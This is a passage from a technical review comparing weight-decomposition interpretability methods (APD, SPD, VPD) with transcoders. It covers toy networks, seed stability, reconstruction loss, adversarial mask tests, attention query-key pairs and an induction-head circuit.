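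Whole subcomponents score lower than their directions because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their corresponding directions. The score is still well above the 0.01 measured before training.

So VPD is more stable than transcoders when the dictionary size changes, but less stable than ordinary transcoders when the seed changes. The training target seems to explain much of the difference across seeds, since transcoders trained on the output match one another even less than VPD's directions do. These scores are also averages, so a score of about 0.5 could mean that most subcomponents have a mediocre match, or that nearly half have a perfect match and the rest have none.

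Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. This position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with their hope that good components are the network's true mechanisms.

### Which parts of the identity matrix are unique

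The disagreement between seeds might be harmless if different runs divide the same components in different ways. The pentagon network with a hidden identity matrix shows how this could happen. SPD found five subcomponents for W, one for each column, as it did in the plain pentagon network. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix, but SPD used only two. In a larger version, with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions, SPD split the identity matrix into ten subcomponents. APD failed on this kind of network.

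The number two follows from the matrix's rank, but the pieces could point anywhere. Choose any angle θ and let

u = (cos θ, sin θ) and w = (−sin θ, cos θ)

These are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The two pieces are uuᵀ, whose rows are (cos²θ, cos θ sin θ) and (cos θ sin θ, sin²θ), and wwᵀ, whose rows are (sin²θ, −cos θ sin θ) and (−cos θ sin θ, cos²θ). When we add them, the mixed terms cancel and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so

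uuᵀ + wwᵀ = I

for every θ. At 30°, for example, the pieces are as follows.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| uuᵀ | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.25 |
| wwᵀ | 0.25, −0.43 | −0.43, 0.75 |
| Sum | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

For any two directions that are not parallel, even if they aren't perpendicular, we can find two reading directions that make the pieces add up to the identity.

The same freedom exists on paper for the columns of W, but there the ablation test removes it. Columns 1 and 2 can also be divided as

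W₁e₁ᵀ + W₂e₂ᵀ = ½(W₁ + W₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ + ½(W₁ − W₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

When only input 1 is on, the network needs both of the pieces on the right but only one of the pieces on the left. SPD penalizes the number of important pieces, so it favors the columns on the left. In the identity layer, almost every input needs both pieces whichever pair we choose. A pair can do slightly better if one piece reads a direction perpendicular to one of the five feature directions, because the network doesn't need that piece when only that feature is on. But the pentagon is symmetrical, so several pairs do equally well.

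In this layer, the whole component, the identity matrix, is unique, but its two pieces are not. Bushnaq and colleagues accept such non-unique pieces in a similar case in another toy network, saying that the pieces of a larger component need not align with any particular axes because the network always uses them together. The uniqueness of the whole component is a modest result here, because the component is the layer's entire weight matrix, which anyone could read off without SPD. SPD adds evidence that the layer has no smaller parts that work separately.

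A stable count of subcomponents doesn't show that different runs found the same ones. Every run would find two, whether it divided the matrix at 0°, 30° or 45°. A stable count is evidence against endless splitting, but wrong units can have one too. For example, a network has the same neurons each time it is analyzed, yet many of them are polysemantic.

The identity layer also shows that low agreement between seeds can be misleading. If two runs split the matrix along axes 45° apart, the best cosine is 0.71 for the directions and 0.50 for the whole subcomponents, even though the subcomponents add up to identical components. Agreement falls further as rank increases. For an identity matrix of rank 100, two unrelated sets of perpendicular axes would have an average best cosine below 0.3.

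If this were the main reason VPD's runs differ, putting the pieces back together should restore most of the agreement. But Bushnaq and colleagues' grouped components score 0.32, only slightly higher than the 0.28 for separate subcomponents. Better-tuned groups might agree more, but most of VPD's disagreement between seeds remains unexplained.

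## A toy network that two weight decompositions describe differently

Comparing runs with different seeds checks whether a single method gives consistent results. APD and SPD can also be compared with each other, on a small network that Braun and colleagues built for APD. Largely the same researchers developed both methods, which are designed to find the same kind of unit and require the components to add up to the network's weights. Their decompositions agree for one of this network's two weight matrices and differ for the other.

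### More functions than neurons

The network receives 100 numbers, each zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. For every input xᵢ, it should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), which is 2xᵢ if the input is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. It has only 50 neurons, too few for each of the 100 functions to have its own.

A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each input a direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. An MLP reads the stream through an input matrix, W_in, applies ReLU in its 50 neurons, and writes the result back through an output matrix, W_out. The transpose of W_E then turns the stream into 100 outputs:

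output = W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x))

Training changes only W_in and W_out. The direct path, W_EᵀW_E x, returns x almost unchanged, so it seems the MLP only has to compute the 100 ReLUs.

A naive solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. Ignoring an input causes an average squared error of about 0.167 when that input is on, so the average error over all the inputs is 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all the inputs about equally. When input 42 was 1 and the others were zero, output 42 was about 1.6 instead of 2. The direct path supplied 1 of that, so the MLP supplied about 0.6.

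To see which neurons produce this 0.6, Braun and colleagues calculate each neuron's contribution to each input's function:

contribution = (weight from input i to the neuron) × (weight from the neuron to output i)

A neuron that reads input i with a weight of 0.5 and writes to output i with a weight of 0.4 contributes the product, 0.2. In the trained network, each function was spread over several neurons, each of which contributed to several functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They avoided the established term, computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

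### One matrix in 100 parts, the other in 100 or one

An APD component can include parts of both W_in and W_out. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components, because some usually stop responding to any input during training. For each of the 100 inputs, they found a component that used mostly the same neurons as the original network. APD therefore divided both matrices into about 100 parts.

They tested these components by ablating half of them at random. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the inputs that were on, and much more when they ablated those too. But some components also performed part of the computation for a second input, so ablating a supposedly unrelated component sometimes caused a large error.

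SPD decomposes each matrix separately. Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 subcomponents in W_in, one for each input, which matches APD's result. In W_out they found only 50, and many of these were important whichever input was on. They concluded that the 50 are pieces of a single rank-50 component, the whole matrix, just as the two pieces of the identity matrix form one component. They did not know beforehand which answer to expect.

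The agreement about W_in is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are linearly independent, so a subcomponent can respond to one input and not to the other 99. Whenever an input is zero, the network doesn't need the part of W_in that responds to it, whatever the neurons compute. W_out doesn't divide by input in this way, because by that stage the 100 inputs share 50 neurons.

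### The case for a single block

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD divided W_out wrongly because k, the average number of components active on each input, was badly chosen. A calculation that doesn't rely on SPD's criteria supports them. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28, reasoning that about one input is on at a time and each needs one component. A shared block for W_out would be an additional active component whenever any input was on, which happens 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That would raise the average to 1.63, so k was probably too small to include the block. But a larger k might not have been enough, because APD also penalizes rank, and the block would add a rank of 50 whenever any input was on.

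They also point out that SPD's subcomponents match the network's neuron contributions more closely, with less shrinkage. But the two papers calculate these contributions differently. For APD, Braun and colleagues multiply a component's part of W_in by its part of W_out, so if each part is 10% too small, the product is 19% too small. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply one subcomponent of W_in by the whole of W_out. Their close match is good evidence about how SPD divides W_in, but it can't show that W_out should stay in one piece, because they used all of W_out in the calculation.

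Another of their reasons is that SPD's masks are cleaner, since none of its W_in subcomponents partly serves a second input. This also concerns the matrix on which the methods agree. And Braun and colleagues had already found a way to clean up APD's components without a shared block. In a two-layer version of the network, they limited each component to rank one in each layer, after which no component fully computed two functions and hardly any function was spread over several components. The untidiness of the original components is therefore not a reason to reject 100 parts. (The limit also made a component of rank 50 impossible, so this experiment couldn't have found the block.)

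Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD's result fits a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. This match would independently support the result if the theory applied to this network, but later work casts doubt on whether it does.

### Changing the importance coefficient

SPD's decomposition depends on β₃, the coefficient that sets the strength of its penalty on importance scores. When Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ too low, many subcomponents of W_in were important for the same input. When they set it too high, SPD split W_out into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as APD had, although many of these subcomponents also had small scores for other inputs. The main scores also fell far below 1, and the masked network reproduced the original's output poorly.

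The reason is probably interference. Suppose we divide W_out into 100 pieces, one for each output. When only input 42 is on, piece 42 is enough to give the right value at output 42. But the neurons for input 42 also serve other inputs, so the original network produces small values at the other 99 outputs, and ablating the other pieces removes those values. Piece 42 is therefore enough only if we tolerate this error. Reproducing the small values takes all 100 pieces, which is more than the 50 that the block needs.

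Let E be the error from ablating the other pieces. Counting every important piece as a score of 1, SPD should prefer the block when

50β₃ < β₃ + E, or E > 49β₃

A larger β₃ therefore favours 100 parts, even though the network hasn't changed.

Dividing W_out by input instead would keep the small values, because each piece would write the MLP's full output for its input. But 100 such rank-one pieces would add up to too much, as the five pentagon components do in the identity layer. To add up to W_out, they would have to work at half strength on average, because the layer has half as many neurons as there are inputs.

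Bushnaq and colleagues consider β₃ right when each subcomponent of W_in serves one input. In general, they suggest choosing settings based on mechanisms that are already known, then trusting those settings elsewhere. This is better than choosing β₃ from W_out, where they didn't know the answer. This approach still assumes that one value of β₃ suits both matrices, and that the small values at the other outputs are worth reproducing.

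### Components that span layers

Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two consecutive MLPs to test whether APD could find mechanisms that span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this test with SPD and also ran it on a network with three MLPs, 51 neurons and 102 inputs.

| Network | APD | SPD, input matrices | SPD, output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP of 50 neurons | about 100 components | 100 parts | one block of rank 50 |
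| Two MLPs of 25 neurons | about 100 components, each spanning both layers | 100 parts, each spanning both layers | one block of rank 50, spanning both layers |
| Three MLPs of 17 neurons | struggled to decompose it | 102 parts, each spanning all three layers | one block of rank 51, spanning all three layers |

The disagreement about the output matrices therefore persists with two layers. More of APD's components also computed two functions than in the one-layer network.

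In the one-layer test, SPD had only 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so it couldn't have found more than 100 in W_in. The deeper networks provide a check on whether this limit determined the result. SPD had 400 subcomponents available in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one, and it still found one part per input.

But the researchers themselves joined SPD's subcomponents across layers, based on which inputs each one served. The results also varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

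### What the network computes

Both groups of researchers described the network's mechanisms as "ground truth", a known correct answer for testing a method. They assumed that the MLP had learned to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) found that it probably had not.

They started from the direct path. The 100 random directions are not quite perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. To give the correct output, x + ReLU(x), the MLP has to make up for this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs:

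MLP output = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The entries of M are zero on the diagonal and typically about 0.03 elsewhere, the usual cosine between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The network succeeds because of these nonzero entries. Bhagat and colleagues trained the MLP directly on this target and varied M. With M set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the naive solution. With a random M, its advantage returned, and it grew as they made the entries larger, up to about 0.03.

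Training with leakage might have found a clever way to compute the ReLUs that would still work without leakage. To test this, they continued training a leakage-trained network without any leakage. Its error immediately rose to the naive level. They also found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions most closely associated with M, and that the combined weights of the MLP correlate strongly with M's entries. But they could not fully explain the network. Weights they constructed from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network.

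This changes the argument about W_out, because the small values at the other outputs are partly corrections that reduced the training loss. A decomposition that discards them therefore loses some of what the network learned to do. This is a better reason to favour the single block than most of those Bushnaq and colleagues gave, but it also undermines their appeal to a theory of computation in superposition.

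The phrase "ground truth" is harder to defend. For the pentagon network, researchers could read the five mechanisms off the weights and check them by ablation. Here they inferred the mechanisms from the task, and the network seems to have solved a different task. One part per input is still a correct division of W_in, but it shows only how the inputs enter the MLP. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use this network to check a decomposition against ground truth, but they report only the 100 mechanisms of the input matrix. No correct answer was known for W_out, so SPD can't be said to have recovered it. APD and SPD share an idea of what a mechanism is, but they still disagree about this 50-neuron network, which was built to test them.

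### A version with a known solution

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, created a better test by removing the direct path, so that the MLP had only the ReLUs to compute. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more. A hundred errors of 0.1 add up to the same loss as one error of 1 when squared, but to only a hundredth of it when raised to the fourth power. The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and the best solution that computes only half of them had a loss about 26 times as high.

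Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain most of how the network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. When they put one input's activation strengths on another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. The output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, so it undoes the first step about as well as a linear map can. Given the sets of neurons, a description with three adjustable numbers has a loss just 13% higher than the trained network's.

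They plan to test APD and SPD on this network, which should show whether each method finds the right sets of neurons in the input matrix. The correct decomposition of the output matrix may remain disputed, because the same explanation describes that matrix both as one linear map that undoes the input matrix and as 100 readouts, one for each set of neurons.

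## Which decomposition best reproduces what a language model does

Nobody has a list of a language model's true mechanisms, so researchers can't check a decomposition against them, as they did for the pentagon network. But they can test whether the parts a method marks as important are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with VPD on a four-layer transformer they had trained themselves, which has 67 million parameters. About 39 million of these are in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations and activations back into predictions. They left that matrix whole and decomposed the other 28 million, which make up 24 weight matrices.

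Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live, as measured by average causal importance. On an average token, 205 were important, or about 2% of the live ones. The last layer accounts for 92 of these and the second layer for only 19. Writing down all 205 takes fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million for the full matrices.

### How well the important parts predict text

Researchers usually score a language model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This model chooses among 50,277 tokens, so assigning them equal probabilities would give a loss of 10.8. Its loss is 2.71, the same as if it gave every correct token a probability of 6.7%.

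Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Bushnaq and colleagues also report "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the decomposed model's loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 9% means the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 9,000 steps.

| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent probability of the correct token | Compute recovered |
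|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Full strength if the importance score is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Equal to the importance score | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9% |

The score of 82% is little evidence that VPD found the right parts. At full strength, the subcomponents add up to almost exactly the original matrices, and any other way of splitting the same sum would score as well. The score is below 100% only because the tested model omits the Δ-components, which hold whatever the subcomponents miss. The Δ-components are tiny, but omitting them raises the loss by 0.01, which is as much as the original model improved over the last 18% of its training.

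The lower rows test whether the important subcomponents are enough on their own. Random masks perform better than the importance scores used as masks, because random masks leave the unimportant subcomponents at half strength on average instead of removing them. VPD also trains with random masks but never with the importance scores as masks.

A model makes most of its progress early in training, so recovering 9% of the compute is better than it sounds. But the measure probably overstates VPD's performance slightly. The original's learning rate fell throughout training, which tends to bring extra gains near the end. A model with a schedule designed for 9,000 steps would probably have done better than the original had at that point, so matching 2.99 would have taken less compute.

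Bushnaq and colleagues could find only one other result that uses this measure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD recovered 8% to 27% with the whole model decomposed. They warn that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally well. GPT-4 is also much larger than the model VPD decomposed, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

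### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing transcoders and VPD on the same model. They trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their transformer, replaced all four MLPs with them at once, and measured how much the loss rose. They did the same with VPD's subcomponents for the MLPs.

A method can always lower its loss by using more parts, so the comparison has to take sparsity into account. The parts also aren't equivalent, since a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices for each MLP. The researchers therefore counted active parts in three ways: per matrix or transcoder, per reconstructed MLP output, and by the total number of parameters in the active parts. VPD had the smaller rise in loss at a given sparsity on all three measures.

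VPD leads partly because, unlike ordinary transcoders, it trains on the model's final output, which is what the test measures. It also trained on much more data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for each transcoder, according to the settings in the paper.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the difference in objectives by training new transcoders on the final output. They then had to decide what each transcoder should receive as input when several are in use:

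- **Clean input.** Every transcoder receives the activations that the original model would have had at that layer.
- **Propagated errors.** Every transcoder receives activations that include the mistakes of the transcoders before it.
- **One layer at a time.** Only one MLP is replaced, so there are no earlier mistakes.

A transcoder that exactly imitated its MLP would do equally well in all three settings. The table shows how much the loss rose for single-layer transcoders.

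| Training | Tested in the same setting | Tested in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean input | as little as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, propagated errors | as little as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD, usual training | 0.32–0.42 in all three settings | |

Once the objectives are matched, the best transcoders beat VPD in the setting they were trained for, but most of them do far worse in other settings. Cross-layer transcoders follow the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with propagated errors learns both to imitate its own MLP and to correct the errors of earlier transcoders. These corrections lower the loss but don't correspond to anything in the original model.

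VPD's stability is an advantage for anyone who wants to study one layer at a time and then combine the results. It is weaker evidence that VPD's units are the right ones. As the researchers point out, VPD's training masks a random selection of matrices at each step, which creates conditions much like those in all three tests, whereas each of their transcoders was trained under only one. Training transcoders on a mixture of the three might close some of the gap, and would help separate the effect of the units from the effect of varied training.

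### The intruder test

A decomposition can predict text well even if nobody can understand its parts. Researchers often check whether the parts are understandable with the intruder test, an odd-one-out test on which guessing scores 0.20. Cao and colleagues used it to compare transcoders.

To test VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues had to decide when a subcomponent counts as active. Counting every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero gave much lower scores than counting only those above 0.1. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

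The higher threshold is defensible because weak scores contribute little to the predictions: removing the subcomponents with scores of 0.1 or less, rather than only those with scores of zero, raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. It also seems fair because the transcoders' top-k rule already discards weak activations. But the improvement shows that VPD's predictor gives many small scores to subcomponents on texts unrelated to their main role.

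Cao and colleagues ran the test on larger models and got much worse results for VPD. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, then scored 200 components per method, with ten trials each.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained to reproduce the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

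On the two larger models, VPD did no better than guessing or barely better, and raising the threshold to 0.01 or 0.1 did not change this. Its components also overlapped. Cao and colleagues listed the tokens that activated each component, then calculated what percentage of the tokens on two components' combined list activated both. The average was 44% for VPD on Gemma, compared with 3% for ASPD. Measuring overlap is useful because units could pass the intruder test even if many were near-copies of one another.

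Adding a local objective improves the result slightly, which fits Cao and colleagues' view that VPD's training signal comes from too far away, but most of the gap remains.

Poor tuning could be another cause. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the penalty on importance is one of VPD's most sensitive settings and usually needs adjusting for a new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same coefficient for all three models. They noticed that the penalty was often too weak or too strong, and added an automatic correction to the version with the local objective but not to ordinary VPD. A separate check with the correction did not change their conclusions. They also trained VPD on 2 billion tokens, far fewer than in the original study. Their results are good evidence that VPD doesn't work on larger models without more development, but weaker evidence that it can't be made to work on them.

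Neither version of the test can show that a unit is a mechanism, because a direction that the model never uses could still respond to one clear topic. A real mechanism could also be active on texts that seem unrelated to us.

### Stronger adversarial searches

A more distinctive feature of VPD is that its unimportant subcomponents are meant to be ablatable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by searching for the one set of masks, shared across 128 texts, that most damaged the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence from the original model's.

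| Steps in the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that token a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 3.84 would mean a probability of about 2%. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8, so the masks found after 160 steps make the predictions far worse than random guessing. After 20 steps, the masked model could still write text that made some sense.

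Bushnaq and colleagues don't require complete robustness, because an unlimited search can exploit harmless interference from circuits the model isn't using. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence of this interference in a trained transformer. The researchers rewrote a one-layer model as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raised the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections normally outweigh it, so the model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly. An adversary who removed those other connections and kept this one could produce a nonsensical prediction that the model didn't need to learn.

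The same experiment suggests that no natural cut-off separates mechanisms from noise. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the effects of the connections from "IN" formed a continuum. If VPD's subcomponents are similar, any list of the important ones depends on how much error we accept. Bushnaq and colleagues largely agree, saying that unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful.

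This excuses some of the failures in the table, but probably not all of them. The search had to use the same masks for all 128 texts, so the ruined predictions look like a systematic fault rather than a quirk of one text. The longer searches may still have found masks suited to those particular texts, which could be tested by applying the masks to new ones. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, and suggest better search methods and a better predictor.

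### Closing an angle bracket

A single prediction illustrates why adversarial masks matter. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and trained new importance scores for this prediction alone, with a penalty that pushed as many scores as possible to zero. Fourteen subcomponents were enough when they used only the scores as masks, but they needed 158 when they also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks.

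The smaller graph is easy to follow. Information about the opening bracket goes to the attention block in layer 2 (layers are numbered from 0 to 3), both directly and through the MLP in layer 0. Attention carries it to the position of "v", where subcomponents in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 raise the probability of a closing angle bracket.

Ablations in the original model confirm part of this account. Removing one subcomponent from the layer 3 MLP lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.158. Removing one from the layer 2 MLP lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. The model apparently still detected that something was open, but no longer identified it as an angle bracket.

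What the smaller graph leaves out is the problem. It reproduces the prediction when everything else is removed, but fails completely under adversarial masks. The larger graph includes five subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention at the position of "v". The researchers removed these five under different conditions:

| Condition | Probability of the bracket after removing the five |
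|---|---|
| Larger graph, with importance scores as masks | about 1.000 |
| Larger graph, with adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Original model | 0.015 |

The original model hardly ever predicts the bracket when layer 1's attention is ablated. The adversarial test correctly shows that this attention matters to the prediction, while using the scores as masks would lead us to conclude that it plays no part. The ablation confirms the adversarial result without relying on any adversary. This is the best evidence in the study that the strict requirement finds parts of the computation that simpler tests miss.

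Bushnaq and colleagues quantify the failure for another prompt, "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586.

| Masks | Graph with 6 subcomponents | Graph with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

When the scores are used as masks, both graphs give "her" a higher probability than the model does. A faithful account should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its top prediction. The researchers explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. Those parts don't need to be suppressed when they are missing, but adversarial masks can bring them back at whatever strength does the most harm.

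The six subcomponents in the small graph also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they capture something that applies beyond the original prompt. The graph shows what is sufficient for the prediction, and Bushnaq and colleagues object only to treating that as an account of what the model does.

The adversarial test is also severe. For a graph of one prediction, it treats every subcomponent outside the graph as unimportant, including those the model needs for other predictions, and the search can change all of them at once. A graph may therefore have to include many subcomponents just to keep the rest of the model stable. Its size also depends on the penalty, which was 0.05 for the bracket and 0.09 for the princess, so we shouldn't read 158 as the number of mechanisms the model uses to close a bracket. Even the 150-part graph falls short of the original's 0.586 under adversarial masks.

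The larger bracket graph did suggest a new prediction. Some of the queries that fetch information about the opening bracket are active on almost every token, and none seemed to depend on the comma. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore wondered whether the model would also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". A closing bracket is the most likely next token there, though its probability is only 0.119. The model does not predict one right after the comma.

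### From a graph to a computation

Even a perfectly robust graph of this kind would not explain how the model computes its answer. Its nodes are subcomponents, and the strength of the connection from an earlier subcomponent s to a later one t is

attribution = (rate at which t's activation changes with s's) × (activation of s) × (importance of s)

The rate of change is a gradient that counts only direct effects, not those that pass through other subcomponents. It is a single number for one prompt, and it indicates that s influenced t but not how t would respond to a different input.

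Suppose two subcomponents have activations p and q, and both influence a third. The third subcomponent's activation is ReLU(p + q) in one network and ReLU(p + q − 1) in another. On a prompt where p and q are both 1, and both subcomponents are fully important, the attributions are 1 and 1 in either network, so the graphs have identical connections. But if q falls to zero, the third subcomponent stays active in the first network and switches off in the second. So we can't tell from the attributions alone whether the network computes something like "p or q" or "p and q".

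Gradients can also miss strong effects, as in Sharkey's example of an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one position. This could distort the bracket graph, because the graph traces information through three layers of attention. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the risk by ablating the most important parts directly, but they can't do that for every connection.

Interactions are easier to describe in a transcoder graph, where a simple threshold turns the sum of a latent's contributions into its activation, but the latents belong to a replacement model. VPD's subcomponents belong to the original model, but they interact through its MLP neurons, where many subcomponents can feed the same nonlinearity. In a preliminary analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that these interactions are simpler than they could have been. They would still have to work out what function each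 set of interacting subcomponents computes before they could turn an attribution graph into an explanation of the model's computation.

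## What each decomposition shows about attention, editing and larger models

Interactions between weight components are easier to work out in attention than in an MLP. An attention head scores each position so far by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query. A softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. There is no nonlinearity between the weights and the scores, so each score splits exactly into contributions from pieces of the weights.

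### One score, many pairs

Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study attention in the language model they decomposed with VPD. Let x be the activation at the current position and y the activation at an earlier one. If the query matrix is a sum of subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ and the key matrix is a sum of subcomponents w_d z_dᵀ, then

score = Σ (v_c·x)(u_c·w_d)(z_d·y)

with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent d. A term is large when c responds to the current token, d responds to the earlier one, and the two write in similar directions. Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

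The model rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so u_c·w_d also changes with the distance between tokens. The same pair can therefore raise the score of a nearby token and lower that of a distant one.

A layer's query matrix stacks the weights of all its heads. Each subcomponent reads a single direction but writes a separate vector for each head, so it can contribute to several heads at once. None of the query or key subcomponents in layer 1 had all its weights in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence that computations span heads, because a subcomponent's weights in a given head may have little effect there.

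### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1. That head gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, but several other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions.

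A pair that is always active can affect attention only because of the rotation. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the softmax's shares. This pair adds most to the scores of recent tokens. If it added 3 more to the previous token's score than to an older token's, it would multiply the ratio of their shares by e³, or about 20.

Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. But subcomponent 316 belongs to 48 pairs, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of its pair with key subcomponent 329. Subtracting only that pair's term from the attention scores destroyed the attention to recent tokens in the same way.

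So one pair accounts for the behaviour in several heads. It is less clear whether the heads perform one shared computation, because if each head had its own always-active query and all of them read the same direction, VPD could lower its importance loss by combining them in one subcomponent. The heads also seem to read different information from the tokens they attend to. The parts of the residual stream they read from overlap about as much as the parts random matrices would read from, or slightly less, although Bushnaq and colleagues call this effect very weak.

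Other pairs in the layer are more selective.

| Query subcomponent responds to | Key subcomponent responds to | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| almost every token (316) | punctuation, line breaks and some common words (119) | looks back to boundaries in the text, in most heads |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs (308) | "it" (218) | links the verb to "it", mainly in head 3 |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs (308) | "there", "here" and "it" (485) | links the verb to "there", mainly in head 3 |

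Subcomponent 308 activates strongly on most of these verbs, including the "is" in "she is", but it is usually important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. The query-key pairs explain why, since a strong query has little effect unless it matches an earlier key. They also show that this matching is crude, because the model often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

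### Induction heads and two facts in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, published in November 2025, applied VPD's predecessor SPD to an attention circuit whose solution the researchers knew in advance. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. A special token S appears twice in every sequence, the second time at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first S. For "7 S 4 9 2 S", the answer is 4.

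Solving this takes two steps. In the first layer, the 4 attends to the S before it and records that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S attends to a token with that record and copies that token's identity. Researchers call the head that does this an induction head.

SPD found one subcomponent in each layer's query and key matrices, and these were active almost only at the positions the two steps require. The first layer's value matrix also had one, but the second layer's had 11, of which about five were active at a time. The researchers attribute this to the size of the vocabulary, since one direction can't unambiguously distinguish 128 tokens. To test the first step, they removed the position information from the query at the 4, and its attention to the preceding S fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

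The decomposed model reproduced the original model's output almost perfectly, but its attention patterns matched the original's less well in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002). The mismatch may lie at positions that don't affect the answer. SPD's losses compared only the final predictions, so they did not directly penalize it.

The researchers then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP, one was active only on "Woods", one on "Bryant" and one on "obe", the second half of "Kobe". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the researchers had to suppress both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions to get the full effect.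 The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

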